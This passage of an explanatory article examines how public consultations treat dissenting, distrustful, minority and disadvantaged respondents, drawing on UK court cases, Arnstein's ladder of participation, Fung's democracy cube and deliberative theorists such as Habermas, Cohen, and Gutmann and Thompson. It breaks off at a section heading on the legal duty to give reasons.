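# Deliberative democracy and the protection of critical and distrustful voices in public consultation

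## What a public consultation is and what it means to protect its critics

In a public consultation, a body invites views on a decision before making it, but keeps the right to decide. Ministries consult on draft laws, regulators on new rules, and local councils on bus routes, school places and library closures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that advises governments on policy, describes the usual arrangement in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes*: the government defines the issue, sets the questions and manages the process, and citizens contribute their opinions. Some consultations draw a few dozen responses, others tens of thousands. Few ministers or councillors have time to read them all, so officials summarise them in a short report, often titled "What We Heard". Opponents of the plan then depend on that report to convey their objections to the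 people who decide.

### From the question to the reply

A consultation has six stages. The consulting body asks a question, people respond, analysts sort the responses, someone writes the summary report, the body decides, and it publishes a reply. An objection can be lost at any stage, including when the body chooses the question.

In 2012 the London borough of Haringey faced a cut in central government funding for council tax relief for poorer residents. It proposed to reduce the relief, and its questionnaire asked how to spread the reduction among claimants. The consultation document mentioned no other way to cover the gap, such as raising council tax or drawing on reserves, and only about 20 of the 1,287 responses suggested one. The other respondents' silence reflected the design of the form as much as their opinions, so it did not show that they accepted the cut. In *R (on the application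 of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), all five UK Supreme Court judges found the consultation unlawful. The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* advise departments to consult while plans are still at a formative stage, and not to ask about issues on which they already have a final view.

Responses arrive as completed forms, letters, emails and notes of meetings. Analysts group responses that make a similar point into themes. Officials or contractors used to do all of this by hand, but AI tools now do part of it. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) reports that Canada's government used large language models (AI systems trained on text that can classify, summarise and write) to process more than 64,600 responses on its national AI strategy.

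A case in Rotherham, in the north of England, shows what can happen between the analysis and the decision. In 2017 the council there consulted on closing the Oaks Day Centre, which served adults with learning disabilities. An outside body analysed the responses. Of the 113 centre users who answered whether to close the Oaks, 109 said no. The wording also mattered here. When the same questionnaire asked whether to keep the Oaks as it was, 72 users said yes, 5 said no and 73 did not know. The officers' report to the councillors mentioned people who were unsure or wanted something different, but left out the figures on closure. Those figures were in Appendix E, but the report never directed readers to them. It mentioned "Appendix E" only by mistake, when it meant a different appendix. The council voted to close the centre, and one of its users went to court.

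In the High Court case *AA, R (on the application of) v Rotherham Metropolitan Borough Council*, Jefford (2019) accepted that the officers' report gave the impression that most respondents were content with the closure or supported it. She still upheld the decision, though she thought the point finely balanced. Opposition had been vocal through years of consultation, two councillors testified that they had read everything, and she inferred that the cabinet had also considered the appendix. A decision can therefore be lawful despite a misleading summary, at least where objectors have made their opposition clear enough elsewhere.

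The last stage of a consultation is the department's reply. The *Consultation Principles 2018* ask departments to publish it within 12 weeks or explain the delay, and to set out how many responses they received, what those responses said and how they informed the policy. The principles state that they have no legal force.

### Votes, polls and citizens' assemblies

After a consultation, a council may go against most of the people who responded, provided that it considers their views conscientiously and does not decide irrationally. As Jefford put it, a consultation "is not a referendum or a head count", although people often read its results as if it were a vote or another similar way of asking the public something.

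A consultation's percentages describe only the responses it received. If 62% of responses favour a plan, the share of the public that favours it may be quite different. A polling firm draws a random sample so that the answers reflect the whole population, whereas most consultations are open to anyone who hears of them and has the time. The OECD points to a large body of research showing that the people who take part are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. The OECD counts polls among the tools of consultation, but only polls support an inference to people who did not take part.

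The organisers of a citizens' assembly send out 2,000 to 30,000 invitations by lot. From those who accept, they pick a group that matches the population in age, gender, location and similar traits. The members meet repeatedly, hear evidence and agree on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 members, and its work on abortion led to a referendum. A member who has doubts can raise them with the others and wait for an answer. People who respond to a consultation mostly write alone and never have to deal with one another, so only the consulting body hears everyone.

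### The idea of deliberative democracy

Deliberative democracy is the body of theory most directly relevant to these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy broadly as a method of collective decision-making in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage, for example by having equal votes. Deliberative democrats add that decisions are legitimate when they rest on free public reasoning among the people they bind, an idea that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas did the most to revive. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson divide the idea into four parts. First, citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons that free and equal people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Second, those reasons must be public and understandable to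 the people who receive them. Third, the process ends in a decision that binds everyone for a time. Fourth, the decision stays open to challenge, partly because it may be wrong and partly because those who lost will accept it more readily if they might reverse it later. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect deliberation to usually end in agreement, so how a community treats the people who still disagree is central to their theory. A consultation is a limited version of this process, in which respondents do not reason with each other, but the consulting body collects their reasons and, if it replies properly, gives its own in return.

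### A clinic and 1,000 responses

In an invented example, a council proposes to close a clinic and serve its patients at a new site. Its public consultation receives 1,000 responses. Of these, 620 support the proposal with conditions, 290 oppose it, 60 say that the council has already decided and will not listen, and 30 report that no bus reaches the new site on Sundays.

An official summarizing the consultation in one line could truthfully write that a clear majority of respondents supported the proposal. But that summary would present 620 conditional answers as plain approval, although none of the 1,000 responses supports the closure unconditionally. It would also leave out the other 380 people, who have little in common with each other.

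### Four groups that writers run together

Warnings about lost voices tend to group several kinds of people together. The first version of Mahajan's study, for example, describes summaries that have lost "dissenting, minority and structurally disadvantaged viewpoints". Dissent, rarity and disadvantage are separate things, and so is distrust. The study measures how long a response is, how unusual it is and what register it uses, none of which shows whether the writer is poor.

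Dissent is opposition to the proposal or to the assumptions behind it, and the 290 are a clear example. Suppose one of them is a surgeon who lives opposite the clinic and dislikes the flats that would replace it. She dissents, but she has money, education and direct access to the council leader, and she trusts the council entirely. Dissent can also be the majority view. Among the users of the Oaks, 109 people (96%) opposed closing the centre, and only four agreed with the council that it should close. A rule that protected minority views would have protected those four instead of the 109 who dissented.

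Distrust is the belief that the consulting body, or those it relies on, will not act honestly, competently or in one's interest. In its *Consultation principles* (2012), the UK government promises to consult only on issues that are "genuinely undecided", and the 60 allege that their council has broken that rule. We cannot tell from their responses whether they want the clinic to stay, since someone may welcome the move and still expect the council to handle it badly. Distrust can also keep people out of the process. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, describes an open letter in which civil society organisations and individuals called the government's online survey biased towards particular outcomes and announced a boycott. They then set up a rival "People's Consultation on AI". No analysis of the official responses could recover what the boycotters would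 have written. The boycotters were also able to organise a national consultation of their own, so they do not obviously lack education or influence.

A minority view is one that few respondents hold, whether or not it is critical. The 30 who wrote about the missing Sunday bus are reporting a problem, without opposing anything or accusing anyone. The American philosopher John Dewey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that democracy involves "a consultation and a discussion which uncovers social needs and troubles", and the missing bus is one such trouble. All the information about it comes from three per cent of the responses. A view that is rare among respondents may also be common in the town. If people without cars seldom answer council questionnaires, the 30 mentions could represent many more stranded patients.

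Disadvantaged participants have less money, status, education or political influence than others whom the decision affects. Counting opinions does not identify them. For example, a low-paid cleaner may be among the 620 and quite happy with the new building as long as it opens early. She would belong to this group but to none of the other three.

The groups overlap, and people with little influence may have good grounds for distrust. But analysts need to establish the overlap case by case, using different evidence for each group. They can usually recognize dissent from what a response says, and they can find rare views by counting. Identifying disadvantage requires information about respondents that many forms don't collect, and the most distrustful people may not respond at all.

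### Five things "protection" can mean

At its most basic, protecting critics means giving them access to the consultation. The OECD observes that open comment periods favour established organisations, because preparing a submission takes time and resources that ordinary citizens often lack. To make its consultation more accessible, Rotherham offered an easy-read questionnaire, flashcards for people with complex needs, and trained helpers. Users of the Oaks were able to take part, but the officers' report still misrepresented them.

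A nurse at the clinic who writes against her employer's plan needs safety from reprisal, and so does a charity that depends on a council grant. The OECD's preconditions for participation include that protesters can air their views safely and that activists can work without fear of violence or retribution. Anonymity would help the nurse, but the council could not reply to her or easily check that she works at the clinic.

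There is also a faithful record, meaning a summary report that states the objection in recognisable terms and at close to its real strength. This commits the council to nothing, but it may be nearly everything the 30 need, because one sentence about Sunday buses could solve the problem if it reaches somebody who can arrange a bus.

The 290 will want an accurate count of themselves, but they can also ask the council to explain why it went ahead despite what they wrote. Barcelona's city hall gave this kind of answer in 2022 to a youth forum of 99 randomly selected residents. It accepted 18 of the forum's 22 recommendations, said it was already carrying out two, and explained why it rejected the other two. In the OECD's view, a public authority need not adopt the recommendations it receives, as long as it justifies its choice and keeps to what it promised at the outset.

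The fifth meaning is a share of power. In some participatory budgets, residents hold a binding vote on how to spend public money. Participants in a consultation by definition have no such power, which is why the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism in 1969. The 60 are the hard case because they predicted that nothing they wrote would matter, and they would expect a council that had already made up its mind to record that prediction accurately and answer it courteously. Perhaps only a visible change of plan, or some power over the decision, would meet their complaint.

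These protections affect the other respondents differently. If the council accurately records the views of the 290, the 620 lose nothing they had a right to. If it gives the 290 a veto because they object, they have more say than their neighbours, which needs a strong justification in a theory that starts from equality. The claim that a consultation should protect its critics is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which critics should be protected and how. Democratic theory might give a special claim to all critics, or only to some, such as those who are also disadvantaged or who know something others have missed. That claim might be to take part in the consultation, to be safe in doing so, to have their views recorded faithfully, to receive an answer, or to share in the decision.

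## Arnstein's ladder and the power of those consulted

A share in the decision is the most demanding of these claims for a consulting body to meet. Sherry Arnstein made that claim in 1969, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, on behalf of the "have-nots", her term for poor Americans, white and from ethnic minorities, who had little say in the programmes meant to help them. Her article remains the standard case against consultation, and Bailey and Grossardt (2025), in *The Arnstein Gap*, counted more than 35,000 citations of it.

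Arnstein drew her examples from three federal programmes. Urban renewal rebuilt run-down city districts, and cleared so many Black neighbourhoods that people called its projects "Negro removal plans". The anti-poverty programme paid for about 1,000 local Community Action Programs, under a law that required the "maximum feasible participation" of residents. Model Cities, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran, gave about 150 cities grants to plan the recovery of poor neighbourhoods. Its money went through elected city councils, which kept a final veto. Arnstein had been HUD's chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities. According to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, she stayed only a year and wrote the article out of frustration with the government's refusal to rethink what participation meant.

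Arnstein defines participation as "a categorical term for citizen power". In her sense, people participate when they help to decide how officials share information, what a programme is for, where the tax money goes and who gets the contracts, but not when they only attend a meeting.

### The eight rungs

Arnstein ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power residents have over the result. She calls the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation, because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" residents. Under manipulation, residents sit on advisory committees that exist to approve plans. In one of her examples, a neighbourhood council signs a proposal for a centre that is supposed to house doctors, welfare workers and job advisers. The centre costs $2 million a year but only refers people to the same queues at the same agencies across town. In her example of therapy,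 a doctor at a Pennsylvania hospital sent a father home with his seriously ill baby and told him to feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to childcare classes and promised that someone would telephone the hospital director, but it did not investigate the hospital.

The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which she groups as tokenism. Residents can hear and speak, but cannot make anyone act on what they say. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half Black and half white, and Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district and two in theirs. A city official answered with a long technical account of land costs that most of the residents could not follow,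 and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer split. Placation goes further by giving residents a formal role as advisers, or by putting a few hand-picked poor people on a board where others hold the majority.

Only the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) count as citizen power. Her main example of partnership is Philadelphia, where the city wrote a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages, showed it to community leaders at a hurried meeting and asked for their endorsement. The leaders threatened a protest, won two weeks to review the application and wrote their own section on participation, which the city included word for word. That section gave the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for staff and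 expenses. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. Delegated power gives residents a majority of the seats. Under citizen control they run the programme themselves, as the all-Black board of the Harlem Commonwealth Council did when it managed a metal foundry and prepared to open two supermarkets.

### Why she places consultation among the tokens

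Arnstein accepts that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step towards full participation, but she objects to consultation on its own because it gives residents no assurance that anyone will take their concerns into account. Officials measure its success by how many people attend, take a brochure or fill in a questionnaire, and can then prove that they went through the required motions. One woman told a surveyor that nothing ever came of his questions except that he earned $3 an hour and her laundry didn't get done that day. In some neighbourhoods, people had begun to demand a fee for interviews.

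A body that consults the public keeps the right to decide, so no public consultation can rank above placation on Arnstein's ladder, however carefully officials run it. The ladder is therefore not much help in telling a good consultation from a bad one, and Arnstein's own cases are more useful.

The first concerns surveys, paid for with anti-poverty funds, which repeatedly "documented" that poor housewives most wanted tot-lots. Most of the women did not know what else they could have asked for, and they assumed that a small request was most likely to produce something useful. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free, prepaid health insurance was possible. This is conjecture, since she cites no survey that offered both. But the method did have a flaw that even perfect analysis of the answers would not have revealed, and it resembles Haringey's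 failure to mention alternatives to cutting council tax relief.

Arnstein recounts a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, that the city's anti-poverty agency called about a proposed Model Cities grant. Her source, an unpublished report to the Ford Foundation, describes the crowd as large and "mostly hostile". Members of the Hill Parents Association asked why residents had taken no part in writing the proposal. The agency's director, Spitz, replied that it was only a bid for planning money, and that residents would be deeply involved once the money came. He and a colleague ran the meeting, with nobody from a neighbourhood group on the stage. Spitz told the 300 residents that the meeting itself was an example of "participation in planning". Because many were dissatisfied, he called a vote on each part of the plan to prove his point, asking who was for a health clinic and who was against. An outside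 observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The votes gave residents no way to object that others had written the plan.

The meeting followed a long history of similar ones and made residents suspicious enough to demand control of the programme, which they largely got. The city passed $110,000 of its $117,000 planning grant to a neighbourhood corporation, which also received 11 of the 21 seats on the programme's board.

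In Denver, planners knew that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and concluded that the residents "badly needed consumer education". The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and that their shops were often the only places nearby to cash a welfare or salary cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of classes. Arnstein heard this from the programme's technical director, so it is an official's account of a success. Even so, the case is awkward for her, because the residents changed the plan through consultation alone. The planners already wanted to help with the cost of shopping but had misunderstood the problem, so the objection helped them achieve their aim, whereas residents in New Haven were asking officials to give something up.

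### From an empty record to distrust

Arnstein's argument starts with what officials can record about a consultation. They can count the people who came and use that count to claim that they considered all sides, even if only some sides benefit. In New Haven, they could have truthfully reported a show of hands for a health clinic. Residents can compare what they said with what the city did next, and after several consultations that bring them nothing, they expect nothing from another. Their distrust is evidence about the process because they learned it from the process. An official who treats it as a bad attitude to be fixed with better publicity ignores that evidence.

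She supports this with a HUD staff study from the summer of 1968, which found residents extremely suspicious of Model Cities after their past dealings with local officials, and "legitimately distrustful of city hall's motives". The study is not entirely independent evidence, because the American Planning Association credits Arnstein and her colleagues with producing the bulletin that published the findings. She also cites a report by a private firm that the federal anti-poverty office had hired to train residents in the north-east. It found that almost none of the programmes there meaningfully shared decisions with residents. City staff did the planning, and residents were the "rubber stamp".

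Distrust still does not prove that a consultation process is bad. A council may weigh an objection fairly and reject it, but the objectors gain no more than if nobody had read it, and they often cannot tell from outside which happened. Distrust that people learned under one mayor may also be out of date under the next. It is nevertheless a reason to investigate how a council treats people.

Arnstein wants to protect people because they lack power, whatever they think of the proposal, so her argument covers fewer people than "critics" or "sceptics" would suggest. In the clinic example, the surgeon who opposes the move has no claim to protection under this argument, since the council leader already listens to her. The 60 people who said that the council had already decided have a claim only if they also lack power. The low-paid cleaner has a claim even though she likes the plan.

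Arnstein also asks for more than a faithful summary. The council could print all 60 accusations word for word and still close the clinic. In her account, have-nots need seats and votes, money to pay their leaders for their time, and the means to hire and fire their own experts. The tot-lot surveys show a similar lack of power. A better questionnaire would have given the mothers the information they lacked, but officials wrote the questionnaire, and Arnstein includes information sharing among the things that have-nots should help to control.

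### Who gets the power, and who can take it back

Arnstein calls her ladder deliberately provocative and admits that it simplifies. Neither the have-nots nor the powerholders are a single bloc, and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. The same practice can also belong on several rungs. For example, a city may hire local people for their knowledge or to win over its critics. Arnstein names obstacles to real participation but does not analyse them. On the powerholders' side, they are racism, paternalism and resistance to giving up power. The have-nots face weak organisations, gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of forming a representative group when people feel that the effort is futile.

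That last difficulty is serious for her theory, because giving power to "the residents" might mean giving it to the best placed among them. The HUD study found that the residents who took part in Model Cities came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young, the more militant or the very poor.

Arnstein also lists the arguments against community control. Critics say it encourages separatism, breaks up public services, and costs more while achieving less. They say it lets minority-group "hustlers" exploit the poor as their white predecessors did, and that it conflicts with appointment by merit and with professional standards. Residents may also win control without enough money to succeed. She says that we should not take these points lightly, but her only answer is that embittered advocates say every other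 way of ending their victimization has failed. That may justify an experiment, but it doesn't show that the services would be good.

Arnstein gives a fuller reply to people who think elected councils already represent the poor. Drawing on the writer Adam Walinsky, she cites Bedford-Stuyvesant, a Black district of New York with 450,000 people and one high school. It received no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years, and got its first member of Congress in 1968 only after a lawsuit. If equal votes have left a district with so little influence, extra power over a local programme looks more like a correction than a privilege. But this argument depends on facts like these, and would not apply to a group that merely lost a fair vote.

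Residents soon lost power in two of Arnstein's examples, having kept it for as long as a stronger government was willing to defend it. She had described partnership as an arrangement whose ground rules neither side could change alone. In Philadelphia, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*, relations between the city and the Area Wide Council were at their best in December 1968, when they had a plan for seven community corporations, four of them under the council's control. In 1969 a close ally of the mayor took over the programme. Arnstein's article appeared that July, and the council sued HUD and the city on 15 August, by the account of the appeal judge Biggs. The U.S. District Court's *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* records that the council sought reinstatement as the programme's citizen participation unit. Lawyers were still arguing the case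 in December 1971. In Chicago, federal officials had backed a neighbourhood organisation in 1968 as the legitimate voice of its community. The Encyclopedia of Chicago relates that HUD stopped insisting on real participation under President Nixon, and that city hall won approval for its own plan and sidelined the activists.

### Objections to a ladder of power

Later critics mostly accept Arnstein's account of bad consultations but object to how she ranks participation. In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, Tritter and McCallum (2006) draw on health services in five countries to argue that ranking involvement by power alone ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring, and that some people value taking part for its own sake. For example, a clinic can improve by combining a diabetes patient's knowledge of living with the disease with her doctor's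 knowledge of pharmacology, without either gaining power over the other. According to Varwell's (2022) *A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, they also say that the ladder mixes up the method of involvement, the type of user and the outcome, and that it overlooks the part users play in defining a problem, as opposed to designing solutions. They add that it has no "snakes", such as one group of users coming to dominate the rest. Tritter and McCallum propose several ladders joined by bridges.

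Arnstein has a good reply to the critics on defining the problem. Denver's residents defined the problem themselves, and Philadelphia's rewrote the opening chapter of the city's application, replacing a paternalistic list of the neighbourhood's problems with an account that included its strengths. Varwell, who works on student participation in Scotland and admires the ladder, adds that the top three rungs arguably include this role already, and that the critics never draw or explain their alternative. The critics' point about snakes is harder to answer, because Arnstein knew that community leaders could exploit their neighbours but her ranking doesn't account for it.

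Archon Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, goes further and calls the ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool. He objects that it combines a measurement of how much influence people have with a judgement that more is better, when some situations call only for advice. He cites John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, and infers that in such cases people need only complain to policymakers. The 30 respondents who reported that no bus reaches the new clinic on Sundays are in that position.

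Fung proposes a "democracy cube" with three dimensions in place of the ladder. The first is who takes part, which ranges from officials and paid lobbyists through randomly selected citizens to anyone who turns up. The second is how they communicate and decide. They may just listen, or they may state their preferences, develop them by learning and discussion, bargain, deliberate towards agreement, or leave the matter to technical experts. The third is how much authority they have, from none, through influence on public opinion and formal advice, to joint government and direct control. At a typical public hearing, which is open to all, a few people state their views and officials promise only to consider them. The organisers of a deliberative poll select people at random, brief them and have them discuss the question in groups, but the poll may also be only advisory. Arnstein's ladder would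 place the two close together, although they are likely to produce very different advice.

Arnstein could answer that they belong together, because in neither can residents make a reluctant official act. Fung concedes much of this when he discusses injustice. He writes that where corruption and exclusion benefit the advantaged, those in charge typically ignore bodies that can only advise, so a remedy needs direct authority. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where a left-wing party took office in 1989 and moved decisions on capital spending from the city council to open assemblies. Poorer people were more likely to attend, since the assemblies dealt with matters such as sewers and housing. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%, and sewer coverage from 45% to 98%. Fung credits the assemblies, though the party had promised to empower community organisations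 and might have spent more on poor districts without them.

The two writers disagree less about Arnstein's cases than about how typical they are. Consultation can be enough when officials lack information that residents have, as in Denver, but probably not when officials or their allies would lose by listening. The consulting body is badly placed to judge which situation it is in.

### What people want, and what they get

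For about 20 years, Bailey and Grossardt have shown the ladder to audiences at planning meetings and professional conferences and asked where participation stands and where it should stand. Partnership was the ideal in over 96% of more than 8,000 responses from 24 countries. Most audiences put current practice at around the third rung, informing. Almost nobody wanted citizen control, which supports Fung's view that higher is not always better, but respondents also wanted much more than consultation. These results may be biased, because the respondents were people who attend such events, one of the two researchers heads a consultancy, and the label "partnership" is bound to appeal more than "manipulation". The labels also worried officials in Kansas City. When a graduate student tried to use the ladder in a survey about a streetcar there, the city asked him to reword it so that nobody would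 get the idea that their government could be "less than democratic", which he took as a request to remove the lower half.

Meeting transcripts let researchers study consultation without asking people how they feel. In 2025 four planning researchers published an analysis of 4,416 meetings of US planning and zoning boards, held between 2006 and 2023. They used GPT-4, a large language model, to score each meeting from 1 to 5 on four measures based on Arnstein's ladder. Involvement, meaning that residents spoke up, averaged 3.23, and engagement, meaning that officials responded to them, averaged 3.19. Alteration, a change in the project or in how the board framed it, averaged 2.47. Concession, where the board delayed, cancelled or modified a decision because of what residents said, averaged 1.81, and fell from about 2.0 in 2013–2016 to about 1.75 after 2018. Meetings scored higher on all four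 measures when civic organisations featured more prominently, and lower on alteration and concession when property companies did.

The pattern fits Arnstein's claim that being heard differs from having influence. But the researchers checked the model's reasoning on only 50 transcripts, where they found it generally sound. Transcripts also miss any change of mind a board has a month later. Readers can't tell from the scores who was speaking or whether the board should have given way. A board could score low on concession because it ignored poor tenants, or because it turned down wealthy homeowners who wanted to keep those tenants out.

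## Why objectors are owed reasons, in theory and in law

Deliberative democrats look at the reasons a planning board gives to people whose objections it rejects, since a score for concessions cannot show whether a rejection was right. They would protect more objectors than Arnstein would, but they ask for less on their behalf. Arnstein would give no special protection to the well-connected surgeon who opposes the clinic's move. Deliberative democrats think the council owes the surgeon an answer, because she too must live with the decision, but not a seat on a board.

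### From the agreement of all to an answer for objectors

Jürgen Habermas gives the idea its most general form. He uses "discourse" to mean conversation in which people who no longer take a claim for granted try to convince one another with reasons. His discourse principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, is that a norm of action is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree" to it "as participants in rational discourse". He adds a principle of democracy for legislation, under which a statute is legitimate only if it "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in a lawmaking process that works through discussion and is itself established by law.

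Habermas also lists rules for such a discussion, borrowing them from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Habermas also requires speakers to justify a claim when asked, or to give reasons for declining. A council that closes a clinic without answering the objections breaks this rule even if it let everybody speak.

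The American philosopher Joshua Cohen turned the idea into a test for political decisions. His *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) describes an ideal procedure in which participants are free, give reasons for what they propose or criticise, have an equal voice whatever their wealth or position, and aim at consensus. Cohen argues that real institutions should resemble this procedure as far as they can. *The consensus paradox*, by Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, quotes his test, under which outcomes are legitimate only if they "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals".

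Gutmann and Thompson start from reciprocity, the duty of citizens to give one another acceptable reasons. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* they rule out reasons that are "merely procedural", such as the fact that a majority favours a war. A council that defends the clinic's closure by citing its 620 supporters has therefore not yet justified it to anyone else. It must explain what is good about the new site and why that outweighs what the 290 opponents would lose.

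All three versions give the same reason for attending to objectors. The decision binds everyone, so the council must be able to justify it to everyone. Supporters already have a reason they accept. Any doubt about the justification therefore concerns the objectors, and the council can resolve it only by finding out what they object to and whether it has a good answer. If it hears only from supporters, it learns almost nothing about whether it can justify the decision to everyone. The 620 supporters are partly in the same position as the objectors, because they all attached conditions and the council must justify ignoring any of them.

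By this argument, anyone bound by the decision who has an objection is owed a reasoned answer, whether they are rich or poor, in a majority or alone. An answer can be good even if the objector rejects it, because Habermas and Cohen ask what people *could* agree to under fair conditions. If the surgeon's only complaint is that flats will spoil her view, the council can reply that the sale of the land pays for the new building, and can go ahead even if she still objects.

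The word "could" also creates a difficulty. Nobody can hold a real discussion with everyone a law affects, so Habermas allows participants to imagine other people's points of view. His critics reply that one thoughtful person could then do this alone. An official might conclude that she can work out the objections at her desk without consulting anyone. Arnstein's Denver planners, who were sure that poor residents needed consumer education, show why that is risky.

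Habermas hoped to derive his principle for moral norms from the rules of argument themselves, so that even a sceptic would have to accept it. Hardly anyone thinks this derivation works, and the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that he needed moral premises about universal respect and reciprocity. Gutmann and Thompson openly concede that their own theory rests on the moral principle of reciprocity. An official who sees no reason to respect the public will not find one in the logic of argument, though few consulting bodies would publicly say they see no such reason.

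### What happened when Oregon consulted on its health rationing

Gutmann and Thompson contrast their view with "aggregative" democracy, in which officials take preferences as given and combine them by a vote, a survey or a cost-benefit calculation. Their main example is from Oregon in the early 1990s, where a state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments to decide what Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, should cover. The commission relied mainly on costs and benefits, and ranked capping a tooth far above removing an appendix.

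After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings, revised its proposals and asked for more feedback. Most observers preferred the new list. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would still exclude, they found more money. Some participants had also objected that rationing care only for the poor was unfair in itself, which went beyond the meetings' agenda.

Gutmann and Thompson count this as a success for giving reasons, although they acknowledge that the poor people the rationing would affect most were absent from the process. It is hard to tell how much the reasons achieved. Legislators may have found the money because the cuts looked bad, and there is no comparable case with the same outcry but no meetings. The case does show how an objection can expose a fault that a count of preferences would miss. Those who attacked the unfairness were disputing the question the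 commission had asked, and they could not have expressed that objection by ranking treatments.

### Why agreement is a doubtful aim

Cohen wanted ideal deliberation to aim at a consensus that people reach because the reasons convince them. But he conceded, in a passage quoted in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, that even ideal conditions bring "no promise that consensual reasons will be forthcoming". In his account, participants then vote.

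Other theorists think consensus is a bad aim even as an ideal. People in modern societies hold values that no common scale can rank, so full agreement is unlikely, and pursuing it may push some groups to keep quiet. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe called the attempt to replace political conflict with rational consensus "the real threat to democracy". The danger for a consulting body is that an official who believes a good consultation ends in agreement has a motive to describe 620 conditional answers as support and the rest as a few remaining concerns.

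Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer add a problem that arises after people agree. Deliberation needs disagreement, so a group that reaches consensus loses what made its reasoning good. They expect its members to stop producing new arguments, forget the old ones and become afraid to dissent. Suppose a parliament bans abortion by consensus because it regards the embryo as a human being. Years later it has to decide whether to allow embryo research. That decision depends on the same premise, which nobody has tested in the meantime.

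They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave wrong answers to easy questions after everyone else in the room had done so, as evidence for the fear of stepping out of line. The other two effects are plausible but rest on more indirect evidence, and they present the whole paradox as something for researchers to test. Still, it suggests that a faithful summary report can be useful even if it does not change the present decision. If the council records why the 290 opposed the closure, its successors will have those arguments when they consider closing the next clinic.

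Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer point out that giving up on consensus altogether would also be odd. Giving someone a reason is an attempt to persuade them, which makes little sense unless agreement is at least possible. Theorists have therefore looked for something short of agreement that deliberation might produce.

In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), the Australian political theorist John Dryzek describes democracy as a contest between discourses in the public sphere. Unlike Habermas, he uses "discourse" to mean a shared way of making sense of the world, with its own assumptions and vocabulary. Council officers might see the clinic as an expensive building with too few patients, while some residents see it as the one place where a doctor knows their family. Both groups can present accurate facts and still misunderstand each other. On this account, a summary written in the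 officers' vocabulary favours their view, even if its count of responses is correct. Dryzek later helped devise a method of representing discourses instead of people, which is one way to keep objections in the record.

Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, propose "meta-consensus" as a more suitable aim. People who reach it still disagree about what to do, but they accept one another's values as legitimate, recognise the disputed beliefs as credible, and agree on which options are under discussion. In the clinic dispute, both sides might accept that quality of treatment and ease of travel matter, that the forecast of patient numbers could be wrong, and that the real options are to close the clinic, keep it or open it three days a week. A summary report that laid out the dispute this way would be more useful to councillors than a percentage,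 and the 290 would probably recognise their views in it.

Someone has to decide which options are legitimate, though, and that power is easy to abuse. If Haringey's respondents had agreed on the options in their questionnaire, their agreement would have reflected the council's choice of which options to leave out. Meta-consensus is worth having only if people can challenge which options count as legitimate. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer argue that these weaker forms of agreement carry the same risk as full consensus, to a lesser degree.

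### Whether losers accept the result

The deliberative theorists Gutmann and Thompson also expect people who get less than they want, or even need, to accept a decision more readily if officials weighed their claims on the merits rather than by their bargaining power. Political scientists call this willingness to accept defeat "losers' consent" and have studied it mostly in elections.

Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, compared voters in eleven European democracies. People who had voted for a losing party were less satisfied with how democracy worked than those who had voted for a winner, but the gap was smaller in countries whose institutions share power widely, for example through coalition government. This fits the idea that losers mind less when they keep some influence, but it is little evidence about the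 effect of giving them reasons. A party that loses an election in a coalition system may still get ministers, while someone who objects to a clinic closure gets at most a paragraph in response. A better test would give people the same unwelcome decision with and without an explanation, as a later experiment did.

Habermas, Cohen, and Gutmann and Thompson think that a council owes its objectors reasons because it is exercising power over them. This argument from legitimacy would hold even if explanations did not increase acceptance. If reasons also calm people down, the council benefits, but it may be tempted to offer soothing ones.

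### The duty in law

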